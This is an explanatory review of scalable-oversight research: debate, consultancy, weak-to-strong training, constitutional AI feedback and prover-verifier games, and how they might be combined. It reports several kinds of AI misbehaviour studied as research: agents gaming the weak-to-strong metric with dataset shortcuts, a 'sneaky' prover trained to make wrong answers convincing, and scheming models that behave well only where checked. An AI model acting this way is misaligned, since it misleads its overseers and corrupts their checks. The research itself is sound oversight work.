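# Combining Debate, Weak-to-Strong Training and AI Feedback to Supervise Stronger AI Models

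## Debate, weak-to-strong training and AI feedback: the three methods

Debate, weak-to-strong training and AI feedback are three methods for training an AI model whose work its supervisors cannot fully check. In debate, two AI models argue over an answer and a less capable judge decides between them. In weak-to-strong training, developers fine-tune a capable model on a weaker model's labels and rely on it to perform better than those labels. In AI feedback, a model does part of the human labeller's job. In the best-known version, constitutional feedback, that model judges answers by a written list of principles. Different teams introduced the methods between 2018 and 2023, and researchers have since begun to combine them. That work raises the question of whether a combination supervises a strong model better than the best single method in it, and it bears on a disagreement between OpenAI,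 Anthropic and Google DeepMind over which method to rely on.

All three methods respond to a weakness in how chatbots are usually trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those marks, and adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly. RLHF assumes that raters can tell which answer is better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of intricate code. No rater could tell whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly, so raters would reward whatever looks right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) warns that training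 on such marks teaches a model to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the blog post that accompanied the paper by Burns and colleagues, calls people in this position "weak supervisors".

Researchers cannot score a training method on questions that nobody can answer. Instead, they use questions with known answers and put the supervisor at an artificial disadvantage, either by hiding information from the supervisor or by using a small model in that role. Nearly every number below comes from experiments like these.

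### Debate

Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the family of methods that strengthen a supervisor, often with AI help, so that it can judge work it could not judge alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a game between two AI models. Each model states an answer to a question, and the two then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and developers train both models by self-play, the technique by which AlphaZero learned Go from games against copies of itself. After training, the model can answer questions directly, without a debate.

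"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose it. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither side lists everything relevant to the choice (the beaches, the season, the cost), because each turn attacks the weakest point of the previous one. The judge follows one line through a very large tree of possible arguments, and if both players are strong, that line is evidence about the whole tree.

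Debate relies on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a lying debater loses to an honest opponent, and the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

An analogy with complexity theory shows how much a weak judge might gain from debate. Let *H* be a judge that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows manageably with the length of the question *q*. If the judge answers alone, it computes *H(q)* and can solve the problems in the class P. If a model proposes an answer *x* and the judge checks it, the judge can settle any question of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some *x* passes the check. These questions make up the class NP, and this setup corresponds to ordinary reinforcement learning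 with a human rater. Adding an opponent who can give any reply *y* changes the form to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some opening statement *x* survives every reply. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, debate with perfect play reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

Suppose, for example, that Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, a count the judge could never carry out. She must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which implies a count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the two half counts is false too, and Bob names it. They keep halving the disputed range until it contains a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. A range of a billion numbers takes about thirty halvings, and before that test the judge does nothing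 harder than adding and subtracting.

Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, and the results assume perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed one unrealistic requirement of the original framework, that the honest debater simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. In the paper's protocols, the honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. All three researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which people now usually associate with debate, although the method began at OpenAI.

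The 2018 paper also tested debate in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two players took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had to name in advance, the honest player won on 88.9% of images. When the liar could change its claim during the game, the honest player's win rate averaged 74.4%, so a good part of the gain came from making the liar commit to a digit in advance.

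Debate assumes that the judge can tell a good argument from a bad one, which worried Irving and colleagues from the start. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a debate over a proof thousands of pages long may come down to a step whose terms the judge doesn't know. Their theory implies that debate works well above some threshold of judging ability, but it does not establish whether people are above it. Recent tests on model judges have had mixed results. In one analysis in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did better, by 6.3% on average,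 when two models worked through their disagreement together than when the models debated, while debate had a small advantage for stronger judges.

### Consultancy, the baseline for debate

Claims that debate helps a judge need a baseline, and the usual one is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and nobody replies. Michael and colleagues introduced it with human participants, most of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The judge had to answer a hard reading question with two possible answers, without seeing the story it was about. A consultant who had read the story argued for a randomly assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions and decided when to stop. Consultants had twice the length allowance of a single debater, so the amount of argument per round was the same in consultancy and debate.

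To reward honest estimates and discourage endless questioning, the experimenters scored each judge by log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. In 52% of the mistakes under consultancy, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled consultant would do even better. In 46% of the mistakes under debate, the honest debater had missed a useful argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the team developed the consultancy condition only in June 2023, months after the debates had started. With GPT-4 as the expert, they found no difference between the two procedures.

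Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with language models as the experts in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They ran three rounds, capped each transcript at 900 words, and used a tool to check the experts' quotes against the story. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Model judges reached 76%, 54% and 48%. Selecting for arguments that a judge would find more persuasive raised the judge's accuracy in debate but lowered it in consultancy, which supports the prediction that Michael and colleagues drew from their error counts.

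Debate's win over consultancy is limited evidence in its favor, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues chose this deliberately, as a worst case of what RLHF might produce. An ordinary assistant is right far more than half the time, so a judge who simply trusted it could beat a judge who watched a debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes the same condition in its summary of the evidence, saying that judges do worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant's assigned answer is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses debate to produce reward labels, includes a judge who sees only the problem and the proposed answer, which is a harder baseline to beat than consultancy.

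### Weak-to-strong training

Debate tries to give the supervisor better judgement. Weak-to-strong training leaves the supervisor as it is and asks how much a strong model can learn from flawed labels. The founding experiment, by Burns and colleagues on OpenAI's Superalignment team, dates from December 2023, and its numbers belong to the models of that time. It had three phases:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, then had it label a fresh set of examples. This model is the weak supervisor, and its labels contain its mistakes.
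2. They fine-tuned a much larger model, the strong student, on those labels.
3. They fine-tuned the same larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the larger model can do when nothing is wrong with its training data.

A single number, the performance gap recovered (PGR), sums up the outcome:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

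If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has covered 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that matches its supervisor gets 0, one that matches the ceiling gets 1, and one that falls below its supervisor gets a negative score. PGR is a ratio, so it does not show the size of the gain. With the same supervisor and a ceiling of 64%, a student at 62.4% would also score 0.6, for a gain of 2.4 points. Computing PGR also requires correct labels, which a supervisor of a superhuman model would lack.

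Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude in training compute, on 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles and the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The students almost always outperformed their supervisors, an effect the researchers named weak-to-strong generalization. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered around half the gap when its supervisor was at about the level of GPT-2. On chess, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On the reward-modelling data, the task closest to how companies train assistants, students usually recovered about 10%.

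They then looked for ways to raise these figures, though no method worked in every setting. The most successful added a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning when the student was small, and OpenAI acknowledged that it did not work on the ChatGPT preference data. On chess, they improved results by training a series of models, each labelling data for a somewhat larger one.

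Weak-to-strong training assumes that the student already represents the right concept before it sees the weak labels. A model that can write complicated code has presumably learned what it means for code to follow instructions, so the labels only need to elicit that concept, not teach it. The danger is that the student instead learns to predict its supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. With unlimited data, plain fine-tuning should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues saw students begin to pick up their supervisors' errors during training when the gap between the two was wide, but larger students agreed with those errors less often than smaller ones did.

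That last result is encouraging, but the researchers gave two reasons to discount it. A future model trained on vast amounts of human text will be very good at predicting what people think, so it may copy human errors more readily than GPT-4 copied those of a small model. The test tasks may also have appeared, in some form, in the student's pretraining text, and knowledge that people have written down is probably easier to draw out than knowledge they haven't.

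Progress on the measured problem has since been fast, but hard to carry over to larger systems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models from the Qwen family and a set of chat preferences. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, which proposed and ran their own experiments, reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the agents had used to develop it. When the team applied one of the agents' leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training, the improvement was half a point, within the noise. Some agents also found ways to score well without the weak supervisor. One noticed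 that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and had the student choose it. Anthropic disqualified such entries. A high PGR can therefore come from a quirk of the dataset as well as from good use of weak labels.

Weak-to-strong training is usually linked with OpenAI, but less so now that Anthropic has run the 2026 experiments. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both those experiments and the 2023 study.

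### Constitutional feedback

AI feedback, the method most closely tied to Anthropic, replaces some human labelling with labelling by a model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to use no human labels for harmfulness in training an assistant that would decline harmful requests but still discuss sensitive subjects. In place of those labels they wrote a "constitution" of short principles in plain English. Training had a supervised stage followed by a reinforcement learning stage.

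The supervised stage begins with an assistant that human feedback has trained only to be helpful, and which will therefore help with almost anything. In one of their examples a user asks for help in breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The developers then prompt the same model for a critique, a written account of what is wrong with the answer, and it replies that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. A further prompt asks it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version advises against the idea. The cycle can repeat, with a principle drawn at random from 16 each time; Bai and colleagues sampled four rounds for each of about 183,000 prompts. Finally they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones so that it stayed useful. (Whether the critique itself contributes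 much is a separate matter: skipping straight to the revision made a noticeable difference only for smaller models.)

The reinforcement learning stage follows RLHF, except that AI feedback replaces human judgement on harmlessness. The model from the supervised stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model is given both answers and a multiple-choice question based on a principle, such as which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The label is the probability that the feedback model assigns to each option, so it reflects how close the choice was. Bai and colleagues mixed these labels with about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model (which they call a preference model) on the mixture, and used it to train the assistant.

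Crowdworkers judged the constitutional models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human feedback for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Part of that difference may come from the instructions, because Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer refusals that gave reasons over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels used to train the other models had probably rewarded evasiveness. With too much training, the constitutional models became preachy or added stock reassurances to most answers to hostile prompts.

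Constitutional feedback relies on the labelling model understanding the principles and applying them as their writers meant. Bai and colleagues tested this on 438 pairs of answers, having decided in advance which answer in each pair was better. Larger models chose better, especially when they reasoned step by step first. From this trend, they expected models above 52 billion parameters, the largest they used, to rival reward models trained on human labels. They set two conditions for using the approach on very capable systems, neither of which a list of principles can ensure: the supervising model must keep pace in ability with the model it supervises, and it must stay aligned with its developers' goals.

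Errors in AI labels also differ from those in human labels. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but with little bias, and AI feedback as strongly biased but with little noise. Different crowdworkers make different mistakes, many of which average out over a large set of comparisons. A labelling model that misreads a principle will tend to misread it the same way in every comparison, and the reward model then learns the misreading.

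## What counts as combining the methods

Most work on these methods already mixes them a little. Khan and colleagues used language models to judge their debates, which is a form of AI feedback, and Bai and colleagues had a model criticise its own answers before rewriting them. If every such mixture counted as a combination, nobody could identify the parts well enough to test whether combining them works. A stricter definition is based on where in the training process each part acts.

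### Four stages of supervision

Supervising a model has four stages. A labeller looks at evidence about an answer, the labeller writes a label, developers train a student on the labels, and developers check the result. Ordinary RLHF is a baseline for each stage.

| Stage | In ordinary RLHF | Examples of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The labeller sees a question and two answers | The labeller also reads a debate or a critique |
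| Labelling | A person picks the better answer | A model picks it, or several models vote |
| Training | A reward model learns to predict the labels, and the chatbot learns from its scores | The student is more capable than the labeller, or the training objective favours confident predictions |
| Checking | People rate the finished model's answers | A separately trained model also scores them |

A protocol combines methods if it changes at least two of these stages, or if it applies two methods at the same stage, as when a judge reads a debate and a separate critique. Each part must also be able to run without the other. Debate in its original form shows the judge an argument and trains the debaters against each other, but it is a single method because the training can't run without an opponent. Labelling answers by debate and then fine-tuning a stronger student with a confidence loss is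 a combination, because either part could be used alone. An experimenter can remove each part in turn to see which one produced the gain.

The definition excludes some claimed combinations. For example, *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) describes the confidence loss from the OpenAI experiments as an extension of the debate framework. But the confidence loss changes only the training objective, with no second model arguing and no judge reading anything new, so adding it to weak-to-strong training does not bring in debate.

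### One research direction or two

In December 2023 Ansh Radhakrishnan, who had worked on debate at Anthropic, and three co-authors described scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization as two approaches to the same problem. Scalable oversight strengthens the supervision signal so that the labeller is again more capable than the model, as is usual in machine learning. Weak-to-strong techniques are meant to make the student generalize well from a poor signal, perhaps through a simple change to the training objective. Of the four stages, scalable oversight acts on evidence and labelling, and weak-to-strong techniques act on training.

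Radhakrishnan calls the approaches orthogonal, meaning that developers can work on either one without changing the other. He still wants researchers to treat them as a single research direction, mix them freely, and compare any new technique from one side with baselines from the other side and with hybrids.

He also explains why the two lines of work had stayed separate. Oversight experiments need a weak model that can at least follow instructions, while generalization experiments are most interesting when the weak model is far behind the strong one. In 2023 it was hard to meet both conditions. The GPT-2-level supervisor in the OpenAI study, for example, was much too weak to take part in a debate. Small models have improved a great deal since, so this is probably much less of an obstacle now.

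If the approaches address the same problem, one test should be able to compare them. Radhakrishnan suggests withholding the correct answers in some domain, letting researchers use any method they like, and measuring accuracy at the end. He limits this test to models that are not scheming. A scheming model deliberately behaves well where it expects to be checked so that it can behave differently elsewhere. He thinks it is unclear how anyone could gain much confidence in weak-to-strong techniques for such models.

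### The dispute over the terms

The question *is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique*, posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical writing on AI alignment, disputes this division. It starts from older, broader definitions of scalable oversight, one of which is ensuring safe behaviour when developers have only limited access to the true objective. By that definition, a weak-to-strong method that makes a model generalize correctly from imperfect labels is itself a scalable oversight method.

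The questioner also doubts that weak-to-strong generalization is a method at all. Burns and colleagues introduced it as an analogy in which a small model stands in for a human and a larger one for a superhuman system. On this reading, it is a model of the problem that scalable oversight methods try to solve, so presenting it as an alternative to debate is a "type error".

The questioner also says that when researchers propose combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight, it is often unclear what the weak-to-strong part is. Sometimes it seems to be only the hope that a powerful model will generalize well from bad labels.

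Charlie Steiner, who answered the question, uses the term for both a research area within scalable oversight and the phenomenon studied there. Researchers look at how a strong student learns what a weak teacher is trying to demonstrate, usually with slight changes to ordinary supervised learning. Steiner would not call this an alignment technique because the description is too general. A procedure that exploits the phenomenon could be one if it specified how people give the demonstrations and how the student uses them. He thinks people should eventually be the weak teachers, and that a trusted weaker AI might supply some extra data but should not be the only source.

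Steiner's distinction answers much of the objection. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs in training, and a technique is a specific way of increasing it. The confidence loss qualifies as a technique because it specifies how the student should treat labels it disagrees with. Plain fine-tuning on debate labels is a weaker case, because the only change to training is the choice of a student more capable than its labeller. The weak-to-strong part of such a protocol helps only if the student becomes more accurate than the labels.

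Researchers use "scalable oversight" in both a broad and a narrow sense. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) lists weak-to-strong generalization, debate and AI feedback together as scalable oversight protocols, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also uses the broad sense. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) contrasts weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight, as Radhakrishnan does. The narrow sense is more convenient for studying combinations, because the broad sense puts debate and weak-to-strong training under the same term. The four-stage definition gives the same result in either sense, because it depends only on what the developers changed.

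### Constitutional feedback, ensembles and critics

Constitutional feedback resembles weak-to-strong training because the student learns from labels that a model wrote. But the labeller is not weaker than the student, and the method does not rely on the student surpassing its labels. Bai and colleagues usually used a pretrained language model as the labeller. When they wanted the labeller to reason step by step before choosing, they used the helpful assistant whose answers they had revised to make the earlier training data.

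The reinforcement learning stage of constitutional feedback therefore counts as one method, in which a model replaces the human labeller. The written principle replaces the instructions a crowdworker would receive, so it adds no evidence about the answers. The earlier supervised stage is closer to a combination, because the model uses the critique as extra evidence when it revises its answer, and an experimenter can leave the critique out. If developers had a small model apply the constitution to a much larger student's answers, the same pipeline would combine AI feedback with weak-to-strong training.

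Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, trained 17 copies of the smallest GPT-2 model on different random samples of science exam questions, then fine-tuned larger GPT-2 models on the copies' pooled predictions. This meets the definition of a combination because pooling changes the labelling stage and the larger student changes the training stage. But it combines weak-to-strong training with ensembling, an old statistical technique, and gives no evidence about debate or constitutional feedback. It is still a useful comparison for a debate protocol, which also uses extra computation to get better labels from weak models.

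A strong student can also write critiques for its own weak teacher, as in one of Radhakrishnan's examples. A human rater compares two answers, asks the model that wrote them to criticise both, then picks one and states how confident the choice was. Developers train a reward model only on the confident choices, or on all of them with a loss that encourages confident predictions. This is a combination because the critiques change the evidence the rater sees, and the filter or loss changes how the reward model is trained. If developers used neither the filter nor the loss, and the reward model was no more capable than the rater with the critiques, only AI-assisted labelling would be left. Training the student specifically to write such critiques does not change this classification, but it gives the student more influence over the labels that will later train it.

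### Prover-verifier games

Prover-verifier games are harder to classify because they have features of debate, consultancy and weak-to-strong training. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a limited but trusted verifier and a more powerful, untrusted prover. In one task, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign, and the prover always tries to get it to answer yes. After training, the prover sends the coordinates of a plus sign if there is one. If there is none, it sends the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier inspects the patch and rejects it.

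A good checking protocol is complete, meaning some prover can always convince the verifier that the answer is yes when it is, and sound, meaning no prover can do so when the answer is no. Anil and colleagues considered eight versions of the game, which differed in who chose a strategy first and when the players saw the question. Good protocols were equilibria in only three. When the prover commits first, the verifier can always guess based on how common each answer is, so the prover does best by sending nothing informative. When the verifier commits to a checking rule first and the players see the question afterwards, every equilibrium is a complete and sound protocol.

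At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to language models and grade-school mathematics. Each round of training had two phases:

1. They trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. They trained a larger prover by reinforcement learning in two roles. The "helpful" role earned reward for solutions that were correct and convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" role for solutions that were wrong and convinced it.

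The next verifier trained on the new solutions too, including the deceptive ones. Training went as intended when the verifier had between a thousandth and roughly a sixtieth of the prover's compute. It became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Human contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work more accurately in later rounds. However, the prover solved about 60% of problems, while one trained only to be correct solved 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

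The prover-verifier game changes the evidence, because readers get solutions written to be easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues compare their set-up to a debate with one turn each, but they point out that the verifier never sees both sides together, which makes the set-up closer to consultancy. A small model's scores shape a large one, but the game is not weak-to-strong training, because the verifier learned from correct answers and the prover's reward also depended on them. The helpful prover, the sneaky prover and the verifier only make sense together, so the game counts as one method.

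Its need for known answers is also its main weakness for supervising models on questions that nobody can answer. Kirchner and colleagues hope that legibility learned where answers exist will carry over to domains where they don't, and they cite the weak-to-strong results as support.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) split the prover in two. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites the solution in checkable form and earns reward for keeping the solver's answer. On a test of grade-school problems, the solver alone scored 57.0%, the solver with the translator 56.9%, and a single prover trained for both goals 22.3%. Kim and Lee suspect the single prover scored poorly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.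 Because the translator is separate, developers could combine it with a student trained on weak labels, which would change both evidence and training, though training the translator would still require correct answers.

These games differ little from debate. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) defines a general version with any number of provers, and two provers competing before one verifier are in effect debaters before a judge.

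### Why gains at different stages need not add up

Two methods can be "orthogonal", in the sense that each can be changed separately, without their gains adding up. Suppose a student reaches 70% after plain fine-tuning on weak labels and would reach 80%, its strong ceiling, with perfect labels. Better labels from debate raise it to 76%, and a confidence loss on the original labels raises it to 77%. If the gains added, the student would reach 83%, which is above its strong ceiling. The two methods must therefore correct some of the same errors.

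In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike writes that either approach could solve the problem alone if it worked perfectly. He expects developers to use both in practice and considers the best way to combine them a matter of engineering details.

One method can also change the conditions that another depends on. The confidence loss helped most when the student was far ahead of its supervisor, so it may help less if debate brings the labels closer to the student's own level. But on chess, students recovered far more of the performance gap when their supervisors were close to their own size, so a better supervisor might make weak-to-strong training work where it had failed. Nobody can predict which effect will be larger on a new task by looking at each stage alone.

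Experiments on AI feedback have shown such an overlap between evidence and labelling. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposed a solution, a second could respond to it, and the first could then reply. The experimenters weakened the model that judged these exchanges by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, each extra turn kept the verdicts reliable for longer during training and improved the trained model's accuracy. With the normal judge, the final reply gave no advantage in preliminary runs because the verdicts were already staying reliable without it, so a stronger judge partly substituted for a longer debate.

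Sang and colleagues found that more accurate labels do not always produce a more accurate student. Pooling raised the accuracy of the labels from 66.1% to 68.9%. The medium-sized student improved from 65.9% to 67.8% and the large one from 67.6% to 68.8%, but the largest stayed at 68.2%. They suspect the gap between the weak labellers and the largest student was too wide. With 2,000 test examples, each figure has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so the pattern is only suggestive.

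Checking the student helps in a different way, because a check does not by itself make it more accurate. Leike suggests, for example, training a model with scalable oversight and then evaluating it with a reward model trained on human labels with weak-to-strong training. The evaluation might expose a failure that the training missed, and developers could then hold the model back. How often it catches such failures depends on whether the two models make different mistakes, and the reward model may have learned from its labels some of the errors that also misled the human supervisors.

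## The combinations that have been proposed

Jan Leike's *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (December 2023) lists eight ways to combine the two approaches. It describes each in a sentence or two and reports no experiments, so a developer would have to work out many of the steps. Leike calls the model that does the work, such as answering questions or writing code, the "policy", and the model that scores its work the "reward model".

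### Better data for the reward model

In three of Leike's procedures, developers first make human judgements easier. They then use a weak-to-strong technique to train their most capable model as a reward model on those judgements.

People can compare two answers more easily with help from an AI assistant, an approach Leike calls recursive reward modelling. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes it as reward models, which have learned to predict human preferences, giving feedback to other models, so that better reward models help to train more powerful systems. Weak-to-strong training is added because people with an assistant still make mistakes, and a strong model that merely copied their labels would copy the mistakes too.

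Li et al. (2025), in *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a similar method, with a weak model in place of the people. For each example, the strong model writes a short decision tree containing what it knows about the case. The weak model picks the informative parts and uses them to write the label. Li et al. report that the method works on six preference datasets.

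In another of Leike's procedures, developers use RLHF to train a model to break a task into subtasks, and to keep dividing those until they can't be divided further. A review of a large program, for example, might become a set of questions about single functions. A reward model, trained on human preferences with a weak-to-strong technique, then supervises only these smallest subtasks. The weak-to-strong technique is needed because some of them will still be too hard for people to judge reliably.

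### Debate followed by weak-to-strong training

The remaining way to improve the reward model's data is debate. Spelled out, the procedure has four steps:

1. Two AI debaters argue over a set of questions, and a human judge decides each debate.
2. Developers collect the transcripts and verdicts in a dataset. In ordinary debate training, they would use these verdicts to reward the debaters directly.
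3. Instead, they fine-tune their most powerful model to predict the verdict from the transcript, using a weak-to-strong technique such as the confidence loss.
4. That model judges new debates, and its verdicts reward the debaters.

Suppose the question is whether a program leaks passwords. One debater points out that the program writes them to a log file, and the other replies that the log is encrypted. The human judge doesn't know that the encryption scheme is broken, accepts the reply, and records a wrong verdict. The strong model may know from its pretraining that the scheme is broken. If most of the other verdicts in the dataset are correct, the strong model might learn to pick the debater who is right, and rule correctly the next time this scheme comes up. But it might instead learn to pick the debater this judge would believe, and repeat the mistake in new debates.

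Debate should reduce the number of wrong verdicts in step 2, and the weak-to-strong technique should stop the strong judge from learning the wrong verdicts that remain.

Step 4 carries a risk that Leike raises for all of these procedures, which is that a reward model trained on weak labels may not hold up when another model optimises against it. Nobody had studied how well it would. OpenAI's 2023 experiments measured how often such reward models picked the better answer, but did not go on to the reinforcement learning. The question matters more with debate, because training pushes both debaters to find whatever sways the judge.

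Researchers have mostly tested a simpler version that leaves out the strong judge. A weak model reads a debate and labels the answer, and the strong student trains on these labels to answer the questions itself. Sang and colleagues used this version. Lang, Huang and Li (2025) also used it in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, and pooled several weak models to cope with the debaters' long arguments. The two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether debate helped.

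### Changing the order and dividing the tasks

Two of Leike's procedures differ only in which method comes first. In one, developers use a weak-to-strong technique to train the policy itself on human demonstrations, then give the resulting model a role in scalable oversight, for instance as a critic or debater. This order makes sense if the critic has to find flaws that the people it helps would miss, because a critic that had learned only to match its human demonstrators would find few of them.

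In the other combination, developers train the policy with scalable oversight and then with weak-to-strong training. Leike doesn't say what the second stage should add. It could extend the policy's good behaviour to questions that the oversight didn't cover, but fine-tuning on weaker labels could also undo part of the earlier training.

In a sixth procedure, developers use scalable oversight wherever it works and rely on generalization elsewhere. Leike gives three cases where oversight may be unavailable: tasks where checking an answer is no easier than producing one, deployment on inputs unlike those in training, and tasks with very little supervision data. He adds that generalizing from training to deployment is quite different from learning from a weak supervisor, though similar techniques might apply.

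For tasks that people cannot evaluate, Radhakrishnan suggests that developers train the model with strong supervision on other very hard subjects that people can supervise well, then rely on it to carry the same standards over to alignment research. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be one such subject, because cryptographers have developed good methods of checking. He thinks this is likely to be easier than the generalization researchers usually have in mind, where people label easy problems and the model extends what it learns to hard ones. He also says that he doesn't know cryptography well and that the transfer is "far from guaranteed". The suggestion would need no weak labels, but it still relies on generalization that nobody can check directly.

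### Using one method to check the other

The last two procedures separate training from checking. One trains the policy with scalable oversight and checks it with a weak-to-strong reward model. The other reverses the roles:

1. Developers train a reward model on human labels with a weak-to-strong technique.
2. They train the policy against that reward model.
3. They use the finished model twice, as the agent that does the work and as an assistant to the people inspecting that work.
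4. They see whether the people find any problems.

If the inspectors find a problem, developers learn that the weak-to-strong step failed. If they find nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the assistant is the same model as the agent and may overlook mistakes it made as the agent. Developers would need to measure how often assisted inspectors find known flaws, perhaps by planting some.

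Leike prefers to use weak-to-strong training in a supporting role, either for validation or to get more out of human labels, because relying on it alone would take a "leap of faith" about questions nobody can check.

### Radhakrishnan's two protocols

In Radhakrishnan's first protocol, a rater makes choices with the help of critiques, and developers either train only on the rater's confident choices or add a confidence loss. He proposed it without an experiment, but OpenAI had tested both methods on labels made without critiques.

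OpenAI's team kept only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the weak supervisor was most confident. This filter improved students when the labels were about 60% accurate, but the benefit disappeared once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. If critiques raise the accuracy of the ratings into that range, the filter may no longer help.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that filtering out wrong labels can lower the quality of the remaining questions, so that the student generalizes poorly to hard ones. Its proposed remedy addresses both labels and questions, and recovered up to 100% of the performance gap for some models on mathematics. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a different filter, which withholds weak labels from the strong model when they are likely to do harm.

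The loss works by changing the target that the student trains towards. In OpenAI's most successful version, the target is

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot \text{weak label} + \alpha\cdot \text{student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1}$$

Here α is the weight given to the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1. It rose from zero to 0.5 over the first fifth of training, or to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose a rater prefers answer B with 70% confidence, so the label for answer A is 0.3, and the student leans towards A, which rounds to 1. With α at 0.5, the target for A becomes 0.65, so the student trains towards the answer the rater rejected. A rater's stated confidence is the kind of label this formula needs. However, OpenAI's loss did not work on ChatGPT preference data, and Radhakrishnan's protocol collects preference comparisons.

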